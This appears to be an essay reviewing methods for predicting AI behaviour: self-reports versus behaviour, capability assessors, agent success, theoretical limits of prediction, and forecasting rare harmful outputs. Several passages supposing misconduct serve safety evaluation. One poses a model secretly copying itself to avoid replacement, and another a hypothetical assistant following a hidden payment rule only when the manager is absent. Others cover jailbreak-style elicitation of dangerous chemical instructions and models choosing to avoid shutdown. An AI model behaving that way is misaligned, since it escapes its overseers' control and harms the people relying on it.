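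Big Five traits may be the wrong thing to ask an AI system about. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that even in people, broad traits predict specific acts weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. People's stated intentions to do a particular thing predict it much better, with a correlation of about 0.47. The researchers therefore replaced items such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious" with items about the task itself, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a game.

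The experiment covered 11 models and four tasks, with 54 runs per model in each setting. The runs differed in the system prompt, the random seed, the temperature (which controls how random the output is) and the version of the questionnaire. For sycophancy, one version had questions about judging independently and the other about deferring when uncertain. In half the experiment, the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, and in the other half they were in separate conversations, so the model could not see its earlier answers.

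The first two columns of numbers show how closely each model's reports matched its behaviour. The last two show how consistent the reports were, and how consistent the behaviour was, across the two kinds of conversation.

| Task | Match, same conversation | Match, separate conversations | Stability of reports | Stability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
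| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

In the same conversation, the average match was 0.25, or 0.40 without the implicit bias task. The Big Five reached at most 0.07 on any of the other three tasks. So specific questions help, but for sycophancy the benefit disappeared when the model could not see its earlier answers. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had primed the behaviour. A model that has just endorsed deferring to others becomes more likely to defer. This is a problem for evaluators because the test creates the agreement it is meant to detect, and a deployed assistant will usually not have a questionnaire in its context.

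Only two models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall match in separate conversations. Qwen3 235B, the best performer in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving models detailed characters to play made their reports steadier in most cases but did not restore the match for any model. For honesty, it reduced the match from 0.53 to 0.38.

The implicit bias result looks the most striking, because models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes went on to pair names and words more stereotypically. But the scoring could produce some of this correlation, since Kocielnik and colleagues reverse the sign of the behavioural result depending on which version of the questionnaire the model answered. Suppose a model's bias is always 0.6. It would count as 0.6 in half the runs and −0.6 in the rest, and two sets of runs would correlate perfectly although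 the bias never varied. If the model also agreed more with one version than the other, its reports would correlate with its scores too. The bias would still matter, but the correlation would not mean that runs with stronger intentions had more bias.

### Questions written for language models

Kocielnik and colleagues compared runs of the same model. A buyer choosing between models, however, needs to know whether the model that reports the most caution also behaves the most cautiously. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that self-reports can help with this choice, but Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found little evidence of this.

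Contreras wrote 300 items about chatbot behaviours, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers, and put each item to 25 models 30 times. Factor analysis of the answers gave five factors, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. He then collected the models' responses to 20 ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them on the same five qualities.

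The average correlation between a model's own answers and the human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the ratings can't explain this, because the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of at least 0.55. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but that figure is uncertain because it comes from only 25 models. The correlation for guardedness was −0.14, even though its ratings were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6's own answers placed it about two standard deviations below the average model in guardedness, but people rated it slightly above average.

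The form of the question also affected how the models ranked. When Contreras measured the same tendency with direct statements and with short scenarios, the two rankings were unrelated. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to fix personality questionnaires by switching to scenarios.

Using another language model to check the answers can hide the problem. For responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by AI judges but at only 0.18 with ratings by people, so an evaluator who relied on AI judges alone would have called this scale a success. The difference between the two correlations was barely statistically significant, and Contreras tested several factors, so it might not replicate.

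### Answering a question and acting as an agent

Researchers often claim that scenario questionnaires measure something as broad as safety or trustworthiness. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that this claim requires two inferences. The first, which they call "scaffold-generalization", is that a model's answers carry over to its behaviour as an agent, when scaffolding gives it tools and memory. The second is that its behaviour carries over from some real situations to others. They concentrate on the first, which they think researchers have neglected, and give four reasons to doubt it.

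A questionnaire gives a model different inputs from those a deployed agent would receive. In their example, the questionnaire states that the model's developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. A deployed agent would instead find a cheerful email about an upgrade among lunch plans, office gossip and a fire safety policy. Nothing would label the situation as a moral choice, and the agent would have to work out for itself that copying was possible.

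The outputs also differ, since the questionnaire allows only a yes or a no, while the agent acts through many small commands, each of which may look harmless. The agent also gets feedback after each step and can change its plan, so it might arrive at a harmful course of action that no single answer would reveal. Finally, the scaffolding changes the system's internal processing, for example by prompting the model to plan or by retrieving notes from earlier sessions. If assistant B's payment rule is such a note, questioning the underlying model will not reveal it.

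These differences make the inference doubtful but don't prove that it fails. A questionnaire could still be useful if its scores tracked agents' behaviour, just as a short written test can help to predict how someone will drive. Some of the evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite is indirect. Scaffolding raised one system's success on a number puzzle from about 7% to 74%, which shows that it changes what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. They also cite more direct evidence from studies in which models that usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out as agents. But refusing a request is behaviour, not a self-report, so these studies show a gap between how models behave in chats and how they behave as agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and treat the inference as an open empirical question. Zhao and colleagues'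 finding that questionnaire answers barely correlate with agents' traits supports their doubts.

### Why reports and behaviour differ

A mismatch can have at least three causes. The model may have no stable trait to report. It may have one but be unable to report it, as when people can't explain how they keep their balance on a bicycle. Or training may have shaped the report, so that the model describes itself as a careful assistant whether or not it is.

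An evaluator can check for the first cause by repeating the behavioural test in fresh conversations, without the questionnaire. If similar situations produce very different behaviour, there is no general trait to report, though there may be an if-then pattern like those of the children at the summer camp. The evaluator should compare average levels as well as correlations, because a model that turned over ten cards in every run would be stable but its results would have no variation to correlate.

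In Contreras's study, the reliable ratings of guardedness suggest that models differ in that tendency, at least on his 20 requests, so their self-reports are probably inaccurate. He suggests that training may teach models to present themselves as careful, with less emphasis on how long-winded they are. Kocielnik and colleagues likewise suspect that safety training changes what models report about bias more than it changes the bias itself. Neither study varied the training, so neither could show whether training had shaped the reports or the models were unable to report these tendencies accurately.

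Base models answer questionnaires almost at random, so comparing a finished model with its base version would not settle the matter. In a better test, the evaluator would train several copies of a finished model on choices between bets, from very cautious choices for some copies to very reckless ones for others, without any text that describes the choices. The evaluator would then ask each copy, in a new conversation, how much risk it takes. If the copies trained to take more risk report taking more, but all of them understate how much, they can report the trait and something, probably earlier training, has shifted their answers.

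If the reckless and cautious copies give the same reports, they may lack access to the trait, or earlier training may have fixed their answer. The evaluator could then train every copy in the same way to describe an unrelated tendency accurately, such as the length of its responses, and ask about risk again. This training contains no information about risk, so if the reckless copies now reported more risk-taking than the cautious ones, the copies must already have had that information. If the reports still did not differ, lack of access would be the more likely explanation, although the extra training might have been too weak to change the fixed answer.

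## How well do profiles predict behaviour on new tasks?

An AI system's description of itself is a poor substitute for testing it, but a profile built from tests is useful only if it helps predict results on other tasks. Researchers have begun to check this by withholding some tasks from the profile, predicting the system's results on them, and comparing the predictions with what the system did.

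### How to score a prediction

Suppose a predictor gives 60 items a 0.9 chance of success and another 40 items a 0.3 chance. The system gets 51 of the 60 and 16 of the 40 right, for a total of 67 successes and 33 failures.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Here there are 67 × 33 = 2,211 pairs of one success and one failure. The success had the higher prediction in 1,224 of them and tied in 843, so the AUROC is (1,224 + 421.5)/2,211, or 0.74.

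Calibration error is the gap between predicted and actual success rates. The usual measure sorts the predictions into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the items:

calibration error = Σ (share of items in bin) × |average prediction − actual success rate|

The actual success rate was 0.85 on the 60 items and 0.40 on the other 40, so the error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

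A predictor can have good calibration and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If the 0.9 predictions had been 0.6, the AUROC would be the same because the ranking would not change, but the calibration error would rise to 0.19. If the predictor instead gave every item the system's average success rate, the calibration error would be zero and the AUROC would be 0.5. A firm needs good calibration to estimate how many of next year's invoices an assistant will get wrong, and a high AUROC to decide which invoices a person should check.

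### Predictions from the demand scales

Zhou and colleagues made their predictions with assessors, which are separate models that estimate whether a given system will succeed on a given item. They trained one assessor for each of the 15 language models. Each assessor was a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose outputs are averaged. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether an item's demand for logical reasoning is above 3. The inputs were the item's ratings on the 18 demand scales and the figure for how hard its answer is to guess.

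For comparison, the team fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model, to predict success from the text of the question. They also trained a random forest on the average of the question's word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the words' meanings. The table gives the AUROC for each method, with the calibration error in brackets. The figures are from the March 2025 version of the paper (*Nature* published the paper in 2026). They are averages over the 15 models, with more weight given to the more accurate models.

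| Items predicted | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned LLaMA | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training items | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.805 (0.032) |
| From held-out tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.740 (0.047) |
| From held-out benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.692 (0.121) | 0.480 (0.114) |

On similar items, an assessor trained on the demand ratings ranks successes and failures no better than the fine-tuned model does. On held-out tasks its AUROC is 0.022 higher, so given 1,000 pairs of one success and one failure, it would put about 22 more in the right order. The difference in calibration is larger, with an error of 0.022 for the assessor and 0.075 for the fine-tuned model. Once GPT-4o has rated the items, training the assessor takes about four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with about 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model.

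A held-out task can still closely resemble tasks in the training data, because the 63 tasks come from only 20 benchmarks. For example, an assessor tested on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, may have been trained on its chemistry and health questions. Withholding whole benchmarks is a harder test. It increases the demand ratings' advantage to 0.055 but lowers their AUROC to 0.747.

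That advantage varies a good deal between models. On held-out benchmarks, the demand ratings reach 0.818 for Llama-3.1-405B and the fine-tuned model reaches 0.712. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, they reach 0.710 and 0.704. Accuracy fell more on new benchmarks for all six reasoning models than for the largest conventional models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to the test set's lack of very hard items and to benchmarks whose combinations of demands hardly overlap. If they are right, a broader and harder test set would help. Until someone builds one, the o1 results are probably a better guide to current systems than the average, since most leading models now reason before they answer.

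The comparison also favours the demand ratings because they come from GPT-4o's judgement of each question, whereas the rival predictors use a much smaller language model or simple word averages. Some of the advantage might therefore come from GPT-4o's understanding of the questions rather than from the scales. Asking GPT-4o directly how likely each system was to succeed would help to separate these two effects.

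An assessor can have a high AUROC without being able to distinguish easy from hard items within a benchmark. For example, if a system gets 80% of the items right on one benchmark and 20% on another of the same size, a predictor that knows only which benchmark each item came from would have an AUROC of 0.80. This could explain some of the 0.839 on similar items, because the training data include the same benchmarks.

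New benchmarks also vary less than the new tasks a firm might give an AI system. Zhou and colleagues chose questions with objective answers that a language model could grade, and left out tasks that require long passages of text. They also removed about 12% of the remaining items because two AI graders did not clearly agree about GPT-4o's answers. These choices make the measurements cleaner, but a firm's work will include many tasks that the team would have excluded.

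### Does the profile do the predicting?

Each assessor in the table takes an item's ratings as input and learns what they imply for its system from thousands of that system's past results. The system's profile of 18 abilities is not an input.

This makes the results weaker evidence for the profile than they may appear. For example, a forest can learn that a system does badly on long chemistry questions even if it handles chemistry and length well separately, and a list of 18 abilities doesn't contain that fact. The assessor's accuracy shows that the demand ratings are informative when combined with a detailed record of past performance. Someone who had only the ratings and the profile might predict less accurately.

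AUROC within a single system is also a weak test of whether the system's overall ability is estimated correctly. If the chance of success is σ(θ − b), items with a lower difficulty b get higher predictions whatever the ability θ, so abilities of 2 and 4 would give the same ranking of items. A profile can improve this ranking only through its shape, for instance if one system is better at science than at logic and another is better at logic.

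Some of the predictive power comes from ratings that don't measure mental abilities. Assessors that used only how unusual an item was, how long it would take and how hard it was to guess reached 0.742 on similar items and 0.644 on held-out benchmarks. Assessors that used only the other 16 ratings reached 0.827 and 0.731. The ability and knowledge scales therefore contribute, but anyone judging them should compare their results with those of the three simpler ratings as well as with 0.5.

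Zhou and colleagues also tried a formula that does use the profile and needs no training on past results beyond those that produced the profile. For each of the 18 scales, it converts the gap between the system's ability aᵢ and the item's demand dᵢ into a probability. It then combines these with the chance of guessing the answer, g:

S = [(Σ σ(aᵢ − dᵢ)^r + g^r) / 19]^(1/r)

The number r determines how much strong abilities can make up for weak ones. At r = 1 the formula is an ordinary average, and as r falls the lowest probabilities count for more. In the earlier example, a system exceeds two demands by 1 and 2 levels but falls 2 levels short of a third. Without the guessing term, the formula gives 0.58 at r = 1 and 0.47 at r = 0.25.

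Of the three values tried, r = 0.25 gave the highest AUROC, 0.757, with a calibration error of 0.106. The trained assessors achieved 0.839 and 0.011 on similar items. The formula was not tested on new tasks either, since the abilities were estimated from the same set of items and r was chosen based on the results. This probably inflates the formula's results only slightly, because only the 18 abilities and r were adjusted.

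The formula itself may cause some of the errors. It averages in the chance of guessing correctly, which is close to zero for open-ended answers, even when a system has no need to guess. At r = 0.25, a system that far exceeded every demand would still get a prediction of at most 0.81. A better rule for combining the numbers might improve predictions from the same profile.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* notes that such a rule is hard to learn from one system. If a system fails many items that require planning, it may be bad at planning, or planning may matter more than other capabilities in those items. Results from that system alone cannot show which explanation is right, but the two explanations imply different predictions for another system.

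In one variant, Zhou and colleagues trained a single assessor on all 15 models, with each model's name as an extra input. It did about as well as the separate assessors, with an AUROC of 0.735 on held-out benchmarks. But a name only identifies a model already seen in training, so it wouldn't help with a new one. To test the profile more directly, researchers could replace the name with the model's 18 abilities and make predictions for several models left out of the training. They could then repeat the predictions with the wrong model's profile. If the accuracy hardly changed, the profile would be adding little.

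### What propensities add

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used the same kind of assessor to test whether propensities improve on predictions from capabilities. Their main test had 360 questions, each with a passage of text. Half of the questions could be answered from the passage, and for the other half the correct response was to say that they could not. The propensity most likely to matter was ultracrepidarianism, or speaking beyond one's knowledge. System prompts made the models over-cautious (−2), neutral (0) or overreaching (+2).

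The table shows the average AUROC with three sets of item ratings:

| Instructed tendency | Capabilities only | With ultracrepidarianism | With all four propensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-cautious | 0.686 | 0.703 | 0.689 |
| Neutral | 0.673 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| Overreaching | 0.670 | 0.689 | 0.689 |

Adding ultracrepidarianism raises the averages by 0.016 to 0.019. In the paper's separate results for nine models at each of the three levels, the AUROC rose in 18 of the 27 cases, fell in eight and stayed the same in one. With 360 questions, the sampling error of a single AUROC is about 0.03 if half the answers are right. The difference between two assessors tested on the same questions is less noisy, but individual changes of 0.01 or 0.02 still mean little, so the evidence for an improvement comes from the general pattern across the cases.

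Again, the assessors received ratings of the questions, not the systems' estimated propensities. This suggests a simpler explanation for the gain. An over-cautious model that tends to reply that there is no answer will do well on the unanswerable questions and badly on the others, so any rating that helps to identify the unanswerable questions will predict its results. For example, if a model gave that reply to 80% of both kinds of question, a predictor that used only whether each question had an answer would have an AUROC of at least 0.80. The assessor could learn this pattern from the model's past results without anyone measuring the model's propensity.

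The experiment's design would allow a stronger test. The same models answered the same questions under three prompts, so their propensity changed while their capabilities stayed much the same. An evaluator could train an assessor on the results from the neutral prompt, estimate each model's new propensity under the other prompts from a separate set of questions, and then predict which answers would change. The evaluator could not tell from the item ratings alone whether a model had become more or less cautious, so successful predictions would be good evidence for the measured propensity.

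Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested 12 models on six ordinary benchmarks, including law-school entrance questions and logic puzzles. They added ratings for risk aversion, sociability and ultracrepidarianism to the capability ratings. On items similar to those in training, the average gain in AUROC was 0.0015, which is easily explained by chance (p = 0.38). When they withheld one benchmark at a time, the average gain was 0.019, and predictions improved for 10 of the 12 models (p = 0.0068).

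That p-value treats the 12 models as independent cases, but they come from four families and were tested on the same six benchmarks. If the extra ratings happened to suit one of those benchmarks, most of the models could benefit together. A claim about new benchmarks depends at least as much on the number of benchmarks as on the number of models, and six is a small sample.

It is also unclear why the ratings should help only on new benchmarks. They might capture something about the questions that stays relevant when the subject changes, or adding any three ratings might have made the forest rely less on misleading patterns. The team left out its scale for preferring red to blue because colour preference plays no natural part in these benchmarks, but that irrelevance would have made the scale a useful control. If it had improved the predictions as much as the other three, the gain would have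 had little to do with propensities. As before, the assessor had no information about which model it was predicting, so the result concerns the value of rating the questions.

### Predicting how agents do

All of these results concern success on short questions. An agent may need a hundred steps to finish one job, so small prediction errors compound. If the steps are independent and each must succeed, a 99% success rate per step gives a 37% chance of finishing, while 98% gives 13%. An error of one percentage point in the predicted success rate per step could therefore throw off the prediction for the whole job by nearly a factor of three.

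Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, avoid this problem by treating each whole programming task as one item. Their model also makes direct use of a measured ability, although it has only one dimension. The agent's language model and its scaffold each have an ability, and the chance that the agent completes a task is

P(success) = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β)

where β is the task's difficulty. For a new task, they predict β from the task's description and related files, using either a language model's ratings or embeddings from a language model. The table shows the AUROC for each method. The baseline uses only the average success rate of the agent or its language model. The last column is the AUROC when the researchers fit the difficulties to all the results, including the ones they are trying to predict, so it is a ceiling and not a forecast.

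| Predicted tasks | Baseline | Embeddings | Ratings | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.824 | 0.840 | 0.945 |
| New tasks, SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.752 | 0.743 | 0.918 |
| New tasks, GSO | 0.718 | 0.756 | 0.778 | 0.916 |
| New tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.767 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| New benchmark, SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.667 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| New benchmark, GSO | 0.637 | 0.724 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

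The baseline is above 0.5 because these figures compare results from different agents, and stronger agents succeed more often. Predicting the difficulty of each task helps further, but accuracy still drops on new benchmarks. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) similarly fits one ability score per agent and one difficulty score per task, and reaches 0.937 on the results used for the fit. A single ability score per agent can therefore describe past results very well. Much of the trouble with new tasks is judging how hard they are before any agent has tried them.

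Ratings beat embeddings by only 0.02 to 0.03 on new benchmarks, a much smaller gap than Zhou and colleagues found between ratings and simple word averages. The tasks and methods differ, but the smaller gap strengthens the suspicion that a more modern baseline would have done better in their study.

The best predictions also depend on information that benchmark designers have but a firm with a new bug to fix normally would not. Ge and colleagues' predictors had access to the correct solution and, for the ratings, to the hidden tests that check the agent's work. When the ratings came from the problem description alone, the AUROC on new tasks fell to 0.786 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.710 for GSO, slightly below GSO's baseline.

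Predictions for new agents were more accurate. When the researchers withheld some combinations of language model and scaffold, adding the model's ability to the scaffold's gave an AUROC of 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.852 from the tasks' average success rates alone. Measured abilities therefore carried over to new agents, which none of the demand-scale results establish. However, other agents had already attempted the tasks, and each new agent's model and scaffold had both appeared in other combinations. The method cannot predict how a new language model will perform.

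Ge and colleagues still predict only whether an agent succeeds. If two agents both fixed a bug, but one deleted a colleague's work in the process, both would count as successes in the data. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and social settings, but leave those for future work. A study of those settings would have to predict how often an agent takes particular actions in new environments, as researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute propose.

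Such a study would also need to score its predictions differently. If an agent deletes files without permission in one run out of 1,000, a predictor that always gives a probability of zero misses every deletion but has a calibration error of 0.001, far better than any figure in the tables above. The researchers would have to report separately how well the predictor forecasts harmful acts, and run enough trials for some to occur.

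## What can past behaviour prove about a new situation?

Zhou and colleagues could check their predictions against the system's results on the tasks they held back, but nobody can check a prediction about a situation that has not yet arisen. An evaluator who wants a guarantee has to prove it from past behaviour and some assumptions about the system, and the weaker the assumptions, the less they can prove.

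### Black boxes

In 1956, Edward Moore studied sequential machines, which have a finite number of internal states. Each input makes the machine produce an output and move to a new state according to a fixed rule. An experimenter can choose the inputs and record the outputs but cannot look inside the machine. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same results but would behave differently in a further experiment.

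Suppose a box has one button and a lamp, and the lamp flashes green on each of 1,000 presses. The box might have a single state, in which it always flashes green. Or it might have 1,001 states and count the presses, flashing green for the first 1,000 and red from then on. One more press would tell these two boxes apart. But if the lamp flashed green again, a box that turns red after 1,001 presses would still fit the results.

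Fields (2012), in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, explains why such an alternative always exists. The rule an experimenter works out from the results could be the machine's complete rule or part of a larger machine's rule. Observations can therefore prove that a machine has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has no more.

The proof works only if the experimenter doesn't know an upper limit on how many states the box has. If the experimenter knew that it had at most 50 states, 50 green flashes would prove that it will always flash green, because by then it must have returned to an earlier state and can only repeat itself. Computers do have such a limit, but it is far too large to help. One gigabyte of memory has 2^8,000,000,000 possible states, a number with about 2.4 billion digits.

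Fields adds that no finite record can prove that the same thing produced every observation. In his example, a Geiger counter reads 3 counts per second when it is one metre from a cobalt source, and also when it is two metres from a caesium source four times as strong. An observer could not tell from the reading that somebody had swapped the sources. But if the observer moved the counter half a metre closer, the inverse-square law means it would read about 12 with the cobalt and about 5 with the caesium. An evaluator has a similar problem if a provider changes the model behind a product without changing the product's name.

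### An agent with a known aim

Moore's machine could follow any rule, whereas *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* works out what an observer can prove about a competent agent whose aim is known. The paper assumes that the agent acts as if it had a causal world model, a set of equations that determine each variable from other variables and hidden factors. The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under this model, where utility runs from 0 to 1. The agent is also "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are exactly right in the setting where the observer has watched it. The observer knows how likely each outcome is after each decision in that setting, but does not know the world model.

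The setting then changes in a way the agent knows about. The agent is "weakly predictable" if the observer can rule out at least one decision because, under every world model that fits the observations, some other decision is better. It is "strongly predictable" if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Blood pressure, Z, is either 0 or 1. Patients come in five equally common types, which the observer can't tell apart. The AI will now treat people who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1. The table shows two world models, here called K and L, that the AI might have. In each pair of outcomes, the first number is for treatment 0 and the second is for treatment 1. A 1 means that the treatment works.

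| Patient type | Usual Z | Usual outcomes, K and L | With the drug, K | With the drug, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

Without the drug, K and L make the same predictions for every patient, and treatment 1 is better under both, so no amount of watching the AI in this setting could show which model it has. The drug makes no difference to types 1 and 4, whose Z is already 1. But nobody has seen how types 2, 3 and 5 respond when Z is 1, and K and L predict different responses. With the drug, an AI with model K will choose treatment 1, and an AI with model L will choose treatment 0.

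### When can the observer rule out a decision?

To rule out a decision e, the observer has to find a decision d that is better even in the worst case for d and the best case for e. Let z be the value at which the change fixes Z, and let c be the context, meaning whatever the agent sees before it decides, such as the patient's age. E_d and P_d are averages and probabilities that the observer has recorded under decision d. The observer can rule out e if and only if some d satisfies

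E_d(Y | c, z) P_d(c, z) / [P_d(c, z) + 1 − P_d(z)] > [E_e(Y | c, z) P_e(c, z) + 1 − P_e(z)] / [P_e(c, z) + 1 − P_e(z)]

where Y is the utility. In the medical example the AI sees nothing about the patient, so both denominators equal 1 and the condition becomes

E_d(Y | z) P_d(z) > E_e(Y | z) P_e(z) + 1 − P_e(z)

The left side counts the successes of d among people whose Z was already z, and counts d as failing for everyone else. The right side counts the successes of e among the same people, and counts e as working for everyone else.

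Treatment 1 works for types 1 and 4, who make up 0.4 of all patients, so its benefit with the drug is at least 0.4. Treatment 0 works for type 4 (0.2) and might work for all the patients whose Z was 0 (0.6), so its benefit could be as high as 0.8. The observer cannot rule out treatment 0, because its best case is 0.4 above the worst case for treatment 1. The observer cannot rule out treatment 1 either, because it could work for everyone (1.0), while treatment 0 is certain to work only for type 4 (0.2), a shortfall of 0.8.

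The result would be different if 90 in every 100 patients already had a Z of 1. Suppose treatment 1 worked for 70 of those 90 and treatment 0 for 40. With the drug, treatment 1 would work for at least 70 in 100 patients and treatment 0 for at most 50, so the observer could rule out treatment 0. This would make the AI strongly predictable, because there are only two treatments. An observer can therefore prove most about changes that produce conditions already common in the tests.

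### What narrows the range

Watching the agent in more settings can narrow the range of possible choices. If a change will fix both blood pressure and diet, it helps to have seen the agent in a setting where somebody had fixed only diet. Knowing how the variables affect one another can also help. Weaker assumptions widen the range, as the paper's variations on the medical example show. Each figure below is the lowest possible value of one treatment's expected benefit minus the other's. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the figure for its rival is above zero.

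| What the observer can assume | Treatment 1 minus treatment 0 | Treatment 0 minus treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The original assumptions | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The AI's beliefs may be wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI has its own idea of health, which it applies to at least 90% of the outcomes that doctors count as good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Instead of the drug, an unknown cause has raised the share of patients with Z = 1 to 90% | −0.55 | −1.00 |
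| Something has changed Z, but nobody knows how | −1.00 | −1.00 |

For the case in the last row, the paper proves that the AI's past behaviour provides no information about what it will choose, however much behaviour the observer has recorded.

Some beliefs also stay hidden in familiar settings. Suppose someone asks whether the AI believes that a treatment would work equally well for the same patient if that patient belonged to another ethnic group. Whatever the observer sees, the difference the AI believes in could lie anywhere in a range of width 1 that includes zero. The observer therefore cannot prove from behaviour that the AI believes its decision is unfair, or that it believes the decision is close to fair. The observer can still measure whether the AI treats the two groups differently.

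The theorem doesn't cover agents that choose without regard to expected utility. The paper extends it to agents that ignore small differences in utility, but the gap between two decisions then has to exceed a threshold before the observer can rule one out. A system might instead give treatment 1 out of habit. An observer who knew about the habit could easily predict what the system would do with or without the drug, but its past choices could look just like those of an agent that chose treatment 1 because it expected the best results. The theorem also requires some knowledge of what the agent wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot reveal this.

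### Failures too rare to appear in a test

The theorem assumes that the observer knows every probability exactly, but evaluators have to estimate probabilities from a limited number of trials. Suppose a system completes 10,000 independent trials without a failure. If its failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance is 0.05 when p is about 0.0003, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. The true rate may be zero, but the trials don't rule out 300 failures per million uses. For n trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n, so an evaluator would need about three million such trials to lower it to one in a million.

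The trials also have to be independent. An evaluator who runs 100 prompts 100 times each has 10,000 results but only 100 situations. If each prompt either always or never causes a failure, the bound on the share of failure-causing prompts is about 3 in 100.

Even a valid bound holds only if use resembles the tests. Office assistant B has a rule that applies when a task involves new bank details and the manager is absent, which happens in one task in 10,000. If the firm tested B on 10,000 randomly chosen tasks, there would be about a 37% chance that B never followed the rule. If the firm tested B only on days when the manager was in, B would pass every test, and even an unlimited number of passes would put no bound on how often B follows the rule in use.

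Evaluators can learn more from each trial by measuring how close the system came to failing. A prompt that produces a refusal in one trial might produce dangerous instructions once in 1,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. They estimate it from repeated responses, or from the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful text. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, there is a 63% chance that it occurs at least once.

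Jones and colleagues forecast the worst prompts in a large deployment by extrapolating from the worst prompts in a small test. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches. They found that −log Q(n) tends to shrink by about the same factor with each tenfold increase in n. Suppose one prompt in 100 reaches 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴. In base 10, −log Q(n) has then shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, it will be 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000, giving probabilities of about 0.002 and 0.017. A tester who tried 1,000 of these prompts once each would very probably see no failures.

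The researchers tried this on four Anthropic models, using prompts that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the test prompts instead of focusing on the worst ones, forecast too low a value 72% of the time. The better method's average error on a logarithmic scale was still equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some of its forecasts must have been very inaccurate.

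Most of these forecasts were of the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. The researchers also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose misaligned answers, such as avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions under different system prompts. In the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the small test had made the model more likely than not to choose such an answer, their average error was 0.14, modestly better than the simpler method's 0.18.

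This kind of forecast requires the test prompts and the later prompts to come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it. Their method also needs the danger to build up gradually from prompt to prompt. B might have no tendency to pay early unless both conditions of its rule hold. In that case, the evaluator could not predict early payment from B's behaviour on other tasks, however precisely they measured it.

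### Prediction without proof

People often make reliable predictions without proving them. Fields points out that under Moore's theorem, scientists can never prove that a model of a system is complete, but they can still build models and use them to design experiments. Engineers, whose example Voudouris and colleagues want AI evaluators to follow, do not wait for proof either.

Suppose a steel rod stretches by 1 mm under a load of one tonne and by 2 mm under two tonnes. An engineer predicts 3 mm for three tonnes, although infinitely many curves pass through the two measurements. The prediction is reasonable because people have pulled many samples of the same steel to breaking point. They know roughly when the stretch stops being proportional to the load, and they know that the rod's thickness and temperature matter but the colour of its paint doesn't.

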